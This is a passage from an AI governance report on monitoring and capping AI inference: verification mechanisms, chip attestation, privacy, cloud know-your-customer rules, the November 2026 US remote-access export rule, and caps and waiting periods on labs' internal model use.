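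As a check, a second person rated the readiness of seven of the twenty mechanisms, chosen at random. The two raters agreed on five, and the second was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 when one-step differences were treated as minor and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. With only seven mechanisms, one more disagreement would change either figure noticeably. The second person did not rate how well the mechanisms withstand an adversary, so those ratings remain one author's judgment.

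Those ratings are much less favorable. Ansari considers adversaries with three levels of resources in four roles: developers, deployers (who operate the service), users, and people who modify a model. Thirteen of the twenty mechanisms are adequate against a user with few resources. None is adequate against a state that deploys models itself, and only attestation, signed records of an agent's actions, and rate limits offer even partial protection. The case for rate limits is the weakest because it assumes that the state must go through a commercial platform to reach a large market, but a state that runs models for its own purposes doesn't need one.

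The gap arises because a readiness rating describes a product, while a regulator needs evidence it can trust even when the provider has a reason to lie. For example, a company can publish safety test results with existing tools, but those tools don't prove that it tested the model it sells or published every result. Output filters are also in commercial use, but an operator that runs its own model can switch them off. Ansari's count of fifteen therefore shows that a law could quickly require cooperative companies to use these tools, but not that the tools would expose an uncooperative company.

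### What concentration changes

Attestation works best when few companies design the chips. Nvidia offers it for its H100 and B200 GPUs, and a regulator that learned to check Nvidia's signatures could use the same procedure at every site with those chips. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, so no other company's system could cover as much of it. But a flaw in Nvidia's system, or a stolen key, would also affect all those sites.

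In-house chips need separate arrangements because Google and Amazon have their own attestation technology for their clouds. A regulator would have to examine each system and decide whether to trust it. Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so checking one developer could take three procedures. None of the four providers Ansari studied offers attestation through the interface customers use to reach its models. Ansari attributes this to the providers' product decisions, not to missing technology. A regulator could more easily change those decisions if it dealt with only a few companies.

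Vertical integration makes the regulator's job harder because fewer outside companies have records of the chips and their use. When Anthropic rents chips from Amazon, Amazon has a contract, a bill and some record of how much capacity Anthropic used. When a company buys GPUs for its own data center, the seller has an invoice. Google designs TPUs, installs them in its own buildings and runs its own models on them, so no seller or landlord has a separate record of that use. Broadcom and TSMC know roughly how many chips they delivered, but not where Google put them or what it uses them for.

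When another company hosts a developer's models, it can also keep records that the developer does not control. According to Ansari, Google keeps the prompts and answers of certain Anthropic models on its cloud for 60 days, regardless of Anthropic's storage policy. For an integrated company, which hosts its own models, a regulator would have to create an independent record itself, through meters, inspectors or a duty to report. Google's sales of TPUs to outside customers such as Anthropic also leave records that its internal use of the chips does not.

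Splitting one answer between two kinds of chip complicates monitoring. In Nvidia's combined system, the GPUs leave part of the work to Groq 3 chips, so they would probably show a different pattern of power and memory use from GPUs that run a whole model. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier did well on Nvidia GPUs that were not in its training data, but they did not test it on Groq chips, TPUs or Trainium. A regulator would need new recordings before relying on the classifier for those chips.

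The split could also make it harder to check answers. A GPU paired with a Groq chip may round numbers differently from a GPU alone, and even the difference between two Nvidia GPUs may be enough to hide a small change in a model's settings. The verifier would have to own the same combination of chips or tolerate larger differences, and tolerating them would give the provider more room to cheat. But Groq chips have too little memory to train a large model efficiently, so an inspector who finds racks of them can be fairly sure they are for inference. The chips alone wouldn't show whether that inference serves customers or produces training data.

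### Models outside the large providers

All of these methods depend on a provider, a landlord or a large building. People can run an open-weight model without any of these, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. Rules that cover only large providers would therefore delay unmonitored access to a given level of performance but would not prevent it.

The hardware needed to run a model can be small. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters takes up 1,000 GB, which fits in the memory of one server with eight H200s. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply a kilowatt per chip, so that server would draw about 8 kilowatts, less than a thousandth of what satellites can reliably detect. Smaller models run on a single GPU or a home computer. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis does not cover consumer GPUs, and Rahman and Tajdari note that monitoring proposals generally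 leave them out.

The owner of a private machine keeps no logs for anyone else and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Ansari also points to networks such as Petals and Bittensor, which can split a single request among computers in several countries, so that each operator handles only a fragment. For models on private machines, the only remaining option is to control the chips by tracking sales or building limits into the hardware. That may work for data center GPUs but is much harder for consumer products already in people's homes.

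Monitoring the large providers would still cover most heavy use, because one server cannot serve millions of people or run thousands of copies of a frontier model. This monitoring would miss a single user with one harmful project.

### The privacy objection

Unlike training, which involves a company's own data and computers, inference involves what individual people ask. Ansari argues that a law requiring providers to monitor requests would resemble communications surveillance more than financial reporting. People consult models about their health, legal problems and politics, and a government with access to records of these requests could use them against critics. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification without restraint could expose sensitive information and concentrate power.

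The physical methods intrude the least on privacy, because neither power meters nor the chip readings that Rahman and Tajdari used record any text. But these methods cannot distinguish a request for a poem from a request for help building a weapon. Daily token totals for each customer would be a compromise. They could reveal that a company was running thousands of agents, but not what the agents were doing.

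Some records that seem harmless can reveal users' text. Many large models send each token to only a few of their many "experts", which are specialized groups of parameters. The near-term log in Ansari's taxonomy would record those choices to sort requests into types such as programming or recall of facts. But Gargiulo and Kulp cite research that reconstructed users' text from these choices, so a regulator that collected such logs might in effect be collecting the conversations.

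Hashes reduce the privacy risk, because the verifier receives text only if it challenges a record, and the text could then be examined in a secure facility without being shown to the inspectors. The operator would still have to store every conversation until the period for challenges ended, which conflicts with a customer's wish to have its data deleted. Attested hardware could instead examine requests inside a protected part of the chip and release only the result. According to Ansari, there is not yet a legal framework for requiring providers to do this while protecting privacy, and it is unsettled whether European data protection law permits monitoring individual requests in the detail that enforcement would need.

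## Know-your-customer rules for rented computing power

A regulator can require companies that rent out chips to find out who their customers are, even if it never sees what people ask a model. Banks already follow such know-your-customer (KYC) rules. An American bank has to verify a new customer's identity, find out who owns a company that opens an account, learn enough about its business to notice unusual payments, and report suspicious ones to the government.

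In October 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed know-your-customer rules for cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. Providers would verify customers who rented more than a set amount of computing power, keep records and report high-risk customers. The government would adjust the amount over time so that the scheme covered only frontier development. Egan and Heim considered this more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's computing power or cut it off at any time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed a wider role for providers, including protecting models from theft, verifying what customers do and enforcing rules against them.

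In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report any transaction in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. They would not have had to report a foreign customer who rented the same chips to run a finished model, though they would still have had to verify that customer's identity.

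The Department did not finish the rule while President Biden was in office. The reports on training were based on Biden's 2023 AI order, which has since been revoked. The identity checks kept their legal basis because they came from an order that President Trump had signed in January 2021. When the government acted on rented chips in November 2026, it used export licenses instead.

### Renting what a company may not buy

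For years, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A provider could therefore let someone in Shanghai use a processor in Kuala Lumpur without the license required to ship that processor to Shanghai.

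In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they already needed a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, even if the chips went to another country. The guidance did not require bona fide data center operators who otherwise followed the rules to stop their work. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not freely buy the chips, but it could rent them from a Malaysian owner.

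Journalists have documented several such arrangements. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a data center there. In November 2025 the same newspaper described how INF Tech, a Shanghai company, gained access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Nvidia had sold the chips to Aivres, a server maker, which sold them to Indosat, an Indonesian telecommunications company whose customer was INF Tech.

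Megaspeed, which buys Nvidia chips for data centers in Southeast Asia, is a harder case. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that its deals with Nvidia came to $12 billion and that some of the chips may have gone to China. Johnson calls Megaspeed a Chinese company, while Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, calls it a Singapore company. Under the new rule, a provider that rents chips to such a company has to know which country the company's ultimate parent is in.

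### The November 2026 rule

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means it applies while the public comments on it. The comment period ends on January 19, 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security will have to enforce the rule, but according to its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it.

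The rule requires a license to export or re-export advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the company knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo. TPP is the export rules' measure of arithmetic speed. More than twenty countries are under such an embargo, including China, Iran and North Korea. Coverage depends on where the customer or its parent is based, though Johnson describes the rule as covering data centers in those countries. A data center in Norway is covered if it has a large Chinese customer.

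"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the government can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. A chip seller therefore cannot protect itself by not asking questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers and chip exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect ownership. A seller that asks, checks and is deceived by a convincing front company probably lacks knowledge, so the rule's effectiveness depends on how good these checks are.

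Operators cannot avoid the limit simply by dividing the chips among their own buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds together the computing power of "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator that imports chips for European customers also needs a license to rent them to a Chinese customer later. A change of use counts as a new transfer, even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. The rule still covers chips built into a foreign-made server, because the usual exemption for products with little American content does not apply.

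Data centers that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters more to an operator that wants to keep buying new generations of chips than to one that has all the hardware it needs. Morrison Foerster calls the Bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so operators may dispute whether they broke any rule before November.

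The Bureau will consider each license application case by case, a more lenient standard than the presumption of denial for shipping a B200 to China. It could use the licenses to require reports from operators or restrict what their customers do.

Exporters now also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because the government considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, which Stan says it must do monthly. Exempt companies must still follow the rule on remote access when they rent those chips to Chinese customers.

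### What 12,000,000 TPP can do

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

Both rentals in the Wall Street Journal's reports would have exceeded the limit. Three hundred servers with eight H100s each have a combined TPP of 38 million, about three times the limit. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips have about 83 million if rated as B200s, almost seven times the limit.

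For a training run of 90 days at 40% utilization, 758 H100s could perform

758 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × (7.78 × 10⁶) ≈ 4.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

with 8-bit numbers, or about 2.3 × 10²⁴ with 16-bit numbers. Either total is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A customer with more patience could pass that threshold in a little over six months with 8-bit numbers, or in about thirteen months with 16-bit numbers. Reaching the American states' threshold of 10²⁶ would take more than five years at the faster rate. The limit therefore does keep a single unlicensed customer far from today's largest training runs. But DeepSeek-R1 took only about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the same chips could perform in 68 days with 8-bit numbers.

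The number of people these chips could serve depends on how much each of them uses. Take a model with 500 billion parameters, which needs 10¹² FLOP per token, and suppose the chips reach only 10% of their rated speed because memory holds them back:

1.5 × 10¹⁸ × 0.1 ÷ 10¹² = 150,000 tokens per second

That comes to about 13 billion tokens a day. If each user asks for ten answers of 1,000 tokens, the chips could serve 1.3 million people. If the model works through 20,000 tokens for each answer, they could serve about 65,000. The chips could instead run 3,000 agents around the clock at 50 tokens a second each. These estimates are generous, since they leave out the work of reading prompts and assume demand is spread evenly over the day. A model that uses only part of its parameters for each token could serve more people.

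Because TPP leaves out memory speed, the limit allows very different amounts of inference on different chips. The table gives the largest number of chips that stays within the limit and their combined memory bandwidth.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips within the limit | Combined bandwidth of main working memory (GB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | 15,832 | 757 | 3.6 million |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 2.7 million |
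| Groq 3 | 9,840 | 1,219 | 183 million |

A customer who rents Groq chips gets about 50 times the bandwidth of one who rents H200s. Groq chips have little memory, so 1,219 of them could hold only eight copies of a 70 GB model, but those copies would produce answers very quickly. For a few agents that must finish a long task quickly, the limit is much looser than it appears when expressed as a number of H100s.

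### Running models and buying answers

The rule does not distinguish between training and inference. The Bureau's summary stresses that the restrictions will make it harder for companies in the listed countries to train advanced models, but its longer explanation refers to computing power for "training or running" them. Only the amount of computing power counts toward the limit, so the provider does not have to classify its customers' work.

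A data center needs no license to run commercial recommender systems, which choose products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. These systems mostly perform inference and can occupy large numbers of chips. A provider that relies on this exemption has to know that its customer is running a recommender system and has not switched some of the chips to a language model, so KYC for these customers still requires monitoring what the chips do.

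Companies can also use foreign chips without renting them, by paying for a model's answers. The rule covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power provided "to or for" a company, which clearly includes renting a server. It is much less clear that a company buying answers has access to computing power, since it chooses neither the chips nor the software and may never learn where the model runs. But the provider's chips are working for that company, and "indirect" could be read broadly. The Bureau's older opinions support the narrow reading, because they treated using software on someone else's server as outside the export rules.

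Few customers who buy a model's answers would reach the limit, even under the broad reading. In the example above, a customer would have to buy 13 billion tokens a day to keep 758 H100s busy. At $50 per million tokens, the price implied by Willison's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, this would cost about $650,000 a day. A large Chinese internet company could afford that. Still, the question matters more for the quality of the models Chinese companies can use than for the total computing power China obtains.

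### Chips in the United States and in China

The Bureau describes the rule as covering data centers "wherever located", but its license requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. An American company that buys chips and installs them in Virginia does none of these, so it appears to need no license even if it then rents them to a Chinese customer. The Information reported in June 2024 that ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was renting Nvidia chips in the United States from Oracle. The gap is large because most of the world's new computing power goes to American data centers. The 2024 proposal would have covered such rentals, but only with identity checks and reports.

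The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give the government a broader power. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that the government could control a foreign person's use of restricted chips over a network as it controls their export. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it also needed the Senate's approval. Wiley describes remote access as outside the export controls until the November rule, so the bill does not seem to have become law before then. According to Johnson, the Commerce Department relied on the 2018 law to issue the rule without first asking for comments. A new law would make controls on remote access easier to defend if a data center operator challenged them in court, and would let the government apply them to chips that never leave the United States.

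A third set of rules covers chips exported to China itself. Under the January 2026 policy on chips such as the H200, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) considers an export license case by case only if the recipient has KYC procedures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The applicant must also list remote users with ties to China and certain other countries. These requirements are meant to prevent, for example, a Chinese cloud company from buying H200s under its own name and renting them to the military.

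These conditions are weakened by the fact that the company checking the customers is in China. The American government can compare the list with its own intelligence and refuse the next license, but it cannot easily inspect the data center or the accounts. A Chinese company may also be unable to refuse its own government. The list is still useful as a written statement, since an exporter that later learned it was false could no longer claim ignorance.

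### Large clouds, small clouds and resellers

Concentrated ownership makes know-your-customer rules easier to introduce. The five hyperscalers, which own 71% of the world's AI computing power, already have the staff to check customers. A hyperscaler can also see all of a customer's accounts across its own data centers, so it can add up rentals that would each look small if they were split among separate owners.

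The remaining capacity is still more than enough for evasion. Companies other than the hyperscalers own about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, of which about a million belong to Chinese companies. The other 4.8 million could be divided into more than 6,000 lots, each just below the limit. The owners of most of these chips don't want to help a Chinese laboratory evade American rules, but a laboratory needs only a few willing or careless owners. A small data center may also get most of its income from one large tenant, which gives it a strong reason to accept a doubtful answer about who owns that tenant.

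Inference can be split across many small rentals. A company could rent 750 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers, put a full copy of its model in each data center, and direct every user to one of them. Using the figures above, it could serve about 13 million light users without reaching the limit at any one provider. Training a single model across the same ten sites would be much harder. The rule on linked data centers is therefore better suited to training, since it covers facilities that work as one system, and ten unconnected providers do not obviously meet that definition.

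Banking law addresses a similar trick. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting a deposit to avoid the report is itself a crime. Banks also file their reports with one agency, which can notice when the same person makes deposits at several banks. Nobody collects such reports for computing power. A government could require providers to report customers who rent well below the limit, perhaps from 100 H100s upward, and then add up each customer's rentals across providers. American law could impose this requirement directly on the hyperscalers, but for a provider in Malaysia it would have to be a condition of buying chips or a duty under Malaysian law.

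Resellers weaken even the hyperscalers' customer checks. In August 2024 Reuters examined Chinese public tender documents and found that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000, through a Chinese intermediary, for an Amazon cloud account with access to A100s and H100s. In such a case, Amazon's direct customer is the intermediary. The purchase was also far below the new rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP, so the rule would not cover it. The 2024 proposal's reseller requirement was aimed at this situation, though it applied only to resellers outside the United States.

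The separate requirement for Southeast Asia and Brazil could make ownership more concentrated. An American hyperscaler can bring chips to its Malaysian data centers if it files monthly reports, while a Malaysian competitor depends on its supplier getting a license and may wait months. Customers in the region would have a reason to switch to the American companies. That would help regulators in Washington, who can supervise those companies more easily, but Malaysia's government would have less influence over the computing power on its own territory.

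### Many small requests

Know-your-customer checks suit training because a developer needs a large amount of computing power for months, usually under a negotiated contract, so the provider can spend weeks investigating the customer. Customers for inference often open an account online with a credit card, and their software may send thousands of requests before anyone at the provider looks at the account. The account holder may also be a company that passes on requests from its own users, in which case identifying the company does not reveal who wrote them.

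In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, to train their own models on the answers. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account. If each exchange took 2,000 tokens from a model with 500 billion parameters, 758 H100s could have produced all of the answers in about two and a half days. Anthropic had good reason to publicize the case, and it inferred the companies' purposes, but the episode fits the economics of distillation. A limit on computing power would not have helped, because the answers were valuable and took little computing power to produce.

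Providers can respond by asking for identity documents before a customer opens an account, or by looking for accounts that share payment methods, network addresses or patterns of questions. Identity checks stop casual abuse but not a buyer of stolen identities. Looking for linked accounts is closer to how banks detect money laundering, and it becomes more effective when a few companies handle most requests. It also requires providers to analyze customers' behavior continuously, which again raises the privacy problems of monitoring. Neither method catches someone running an open-weight model on a rented server, because the cloud company sees only a customer with a few chips.

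Cloud companies and their trade groups have objected to the cost of KYC since the 2024 proposal. They argued that identity checks on every foreign customer would slow ordinary sales and send those customers to providers outside the United States. They also said they could not reliably report who was training a large model, because they do not normally look at what customers run. This second objection is stronger against a rule that depends on the customer's purpose than against the November rule, which mostly depends on an amount the provider already measures for billing.

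The cost of complying with the November rule depends on whether the limit applies to each customer separately or to all customers from the listed countries combined. The Bureau refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to "customers" from those countries, which could mean their combined rentals. If each customer has a separate limit, a provider needs to investigate only the largest ones. At $2.50 an hour per chip, a customer with 758 H100s pays almost $17 million a year, so a thorough check would cost little compared with that revenue. If the rentals are combined, a hundred Chinese startups with eight H100s each would put a provider over the limit, and it would have to know the ultimate owner of even its small customers.

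Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method for adding up linked sites to be key topics in industry comments. It also suggests that operators consider keeping chips for customers from the listed countries separate from other customers' chips. This would make it easier to prove how much computing power those customers receive, but it could leave chips idle. Operators save money by moving spare capacity to whichever customer needs it, which matters most for inference because demand changes from hour to hour.

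## Caps on running models

The 12,000,000 TPP limit on remote access is one form of deployment cap. Such caps can limit the chips sold to a country, the capacity of a site or customer, or the computation used for one model or purpose. They can also set the date when a company may start using a model.

| What the cap limits | Who counts | Who enforces | What has been tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to a country | Exporters, with the government adding up their sales | The export control agency | Country allocations, never enforced; a limit on sales to China since January 2026 |
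| Capacity at a site or for a customer | Data center operators | The export control agency, or the operator itself | The November 2026 rule; commercial quotas |
| Computation or copies for a model or purpose | The developer, with an auditor | A regulator or treaty body | OpenAI's own restrictions on one model |
| Date of use | The developer, with inspectors | A regulator, or the developer itself | Anthropic's 14-day trial |

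### Chips sold to a country

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, was the broadest attempt to ration chips by country. Close allies could have bought chips almost freely, countries under an American arms embargo would have remained barred, and most others would have received a fixed allocation. The rule also restricted exports of some models' parameters, which would have limited where companies could run those models. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster. The administration formally rescinded most of the rule in November 2026, including the controls on parameters. Because the allocations were never enforced, nobody knows whether they would have worked.

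A narrower limit is in force for China. Under the January 2026 policy, an exporter that wants its license application considered case by case must certify that its total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of what it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. Exporters count their own shipments, and the Bureau of Industry and Security states that it will routinely check the certifications. If a company had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send up to 500,000 to China. Those chips would increase the computing power that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025 by about half, not counting smuggled chips.

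Because the limit is a proportion, it rises with American sales. It also applies to each product separately, so an exporter with two eligible chips has two allowances. A chip sold only in China would have an allowance of zero, so the policy removes the incentive to design another China-only chip like the H20.

Caps on sales don't restrict what buyers do with the chips, and they miss chips that enter a country illegally. Epoch AI cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. A cap on the computing capacity at a site or available to a customer can still apply after chips are sold, but it depends on the operator knowing who its customers are.

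### Inference inside laboratories

Limits on sales to customers do not affect a laboratory that runs models for its own research. Its agents can write code, run experiments and generate training data for the next model before the public has access to the current one.

OpenAI's researchers already make substantial use of coding agents. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reported that, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day in mid-August, and researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. Across the research organization, agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day.

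*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* (Emberson, October 2026) reported Epoch AI's finding that the value of OpenAI's coding-agent use at customer prices had recently been doubling about once a month. OpenAI doesn't pay those prices, so the finding doesn't measure the company's costs. Token counts show similar growth. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, which is a doubling about every five weeks.

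Research agents may still use only a small part of a laboratory's chips. At $2.50 an hour, $7,000 rents about 117 H100s for a day. If OpenAI's prices at least cover the cost of its chips, a thousand researchers at that level of use would need no more than 117,000 H100s, or 7% of the company's estimated computing power at the end of 2025. A cap on a laboratory's total computation would therefore leave plenty of room for research agents, so a regulator who wanted to slow them would have to limit their use specifically. But if their use doubled four more times, it would take up all of that 2025 computing power, so growth at this pace cannot last long.

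### Computation for a model or purpose

MIRI's proposed treaty limits the computation used to create a model. According to Ruiloba Portilla, it has three thresholds:

- Above 10²² FLOP, a training run would need to be declared, approved and monitored.
- Above 10²³ FLOP, post-training would be prohibited.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training would be prohibited.

None of the three thresholds limits how much computation people may use to run a finished model. The post-training threshold would presumably restrict inference done during reinforcement learning. A model with 70 billion parameters could generate about 700 billion tokens before reaching 10²³ FLOP, not counting the computation that adjusts its parameters. If the model generated the same tokens for a customer, they would not count toward any threshold.

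Ruiloba Portilla argues that plateaus weaken Ord's warning that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could perform like one trained with 10²⁷. The estimated exchange rate does not weaken it, because at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference per order of training, each order of inference is worth 1 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 0.71 orders of training, almost exactly Ord's 0.7. The treaty's protection against inference scaling therefore depends on where performance stops improving, and researchers have not yet found that point for some long tasks.

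A cap could instead apply to the number of copies of a model, but copies are hard to count. One set of parameters in memory can serve hundreds of users at once, and counting agents requires defining a single run, which is also hard. Such a count is also a poor measure of capability. Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly 2 billion agents could soon exist, but only if they run on models that need little compute.

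A restriction on one model can move computation to others, as OpenAI found in August 2026. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company allowed researchers to run it only in more secure environments. Over the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Allocations to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the chips before the restriction, and that the total allocated to all models fell by only about 2%.

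A cap on computation used for a particular purpose would cover all of a company's models. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose limiting the share of computation that a company uses to make its models more capable. For every job, the company would log the chip-hours, the type of chip, the user and, for inference, whether the output feeds into training. It would convert the totals to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the result, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. Internal coding agents and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning would count toward the cap if they served capabilities research. In the proposal's illustration, this research falls from 64% of a company's computation to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%.

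Deciding what counts as capabilities research is harder than counting chip-hours. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work, so they would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. The simplest definition would include everything an AI company does, but they exclude safety research, to encourage more of it, and outside access to models, because it spreads power and information about what the models can do.

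Dean and Larsen acknowledge that their basic accounting method could not withstand a company determined to cheat. They think extra measures could reduce the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's computation, a company capped at 15% could reach 21% without being caught. The 6% figure is an estimate, since nobody has built such a system and no company has yet operated under such a cap.

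### Waiting before internal use

A waiting period limits when a laboratory may use a model, regardless of how much it uses it. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed speed limits on AI development as part of federal legislation (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A company that had trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which each model designs its successor without human involvement, and does so faster than the model before it.

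Anthropic is trying a shorter version, in which it waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) calls the offer inadequate, and he has argued for stopping rather than slowing down.

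Other critics have tried to calculate the effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gould and Bostock (2026) also used one to look at superintelligence (ASI), AI far beyond human ability, in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Milestone | Delay from a 14-day wait | Delay from a longer wait |
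|---|---|---|
| AI research fully automated (Lifland) | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60–90 days) |
| Nearly all office work automated (Lifland) | About 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days) |

The delays are short because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. OpenAI's experience with Astra supports this explanation, since its researchers switched much of their computing to other models. Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's modeling, so they are not independent evidence. Lifland's figures for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's version covers only significantly more capable models, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps.

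An inspector would have to establish when training ended, which is difficult if a company keeps training a model while using it. The inspector would also have to know what the new model was doing during the wait. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could use unmonitored computers to break the rule, so even a rule about dates requires reliable records of computation. Amodei's proposed law would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which could help them find such use.

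In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a 2026 LessWrong post, elifland and romeo rate caps on research computation as equal to or slightly better than waiting periods. They would ideally combine the two, because the cap slows research immediately and the waiting period has longer-term benefits.

### How efficiency loosens a cap

A fixed cap allows more work each year if models need less computation for the same task. The best-known figures on this trend measure prices. Ruiloba Portilla cites Epoch AI's estimate that the price of a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year between April 2023 and March 2025, with a median of 50. Ruiloba Portilla's own median, for the cost of running a set of benchmarks, is a factor of 73 a year. This figure is very uncertain, because an average weighted toward the more precise trends is 32,000, or 27 without one outlying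 performance level.

More recent work finds slower price declines. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), another Epoch AI study, estimates a factor of 13 a year across five benchmarks. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates a factor of 5 to 10 a year for the models that offer the best performance for their price. It counts all the tokens a model used on a benchmark, which matters because a reasoning model can be cheap per token but use many more tokens.

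Prices can fall without any change in computation. A provider may accept a lower profit to compete, or buy chips that do the same arithmetic for less money. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects. They looked at open-weight models, which any provider can offer, so competition should keep prices close to cost. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they were left with an improvement of about a factor of 3 a year. This may still overstate the fall in computation, since operators can also cut costs by keeping their chips busier.

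Suppose a regulator limits a laboratory's research agents to 10²² FLOP a day. A task that takes a million tokens from a model with 500 billion parameters uses 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the agents can complete 10,000 such tasks a day. If the computation per task falls by a factor of 3 each year, the number after t years is

10,000 × 3ᵗ

The same cap allows 30,000 tasks a day after one year and 90,000 after two. To keep the number at 10,000, the regulator would have to lower the cap to 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²¹ after two.

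How quickly a cap loosens also depends on its unit. The table assumes the computation per task falls by a factor of 3 a year. For the cap on a share of computation, it also assumes the company's computing power grows by a factor of 3.4 a year, the rate Epoch AI estimates for the world's inference capacity.

| Unit of the cap | Yearly growth in permitted work | Time until the cap permits ten times the work |
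|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 3-fold | 25 months |
| Share of a company's computation | 10-fold | 12 months |
| Dollars, at Roodman's rate | 13-fold | 11 months |
| Dollars, at Epoch AI's earlier median | 50-fold | 7 months |

A cap on the share of computation used for capabilities research loosens as total computation grows, even if algorithms don't improve. If a company cuts this research from 64% of its computation to 15% but quadruples its computing power every year, the research will have as much computation as before in just over a year. This is consistent with the estimate of Larsen and Dean (2026), in a blog version of their proposal, that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (very rapid progress driven by AI improving itself) by about a year.

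A 60-day waiting period, by contrast, becomes stricter when progress speeds up, which is when it is most needed. Models then improve more in 60 days, so the laboratory has to do its research with a model that is further behind its newest one.

### Rationing by a few companies

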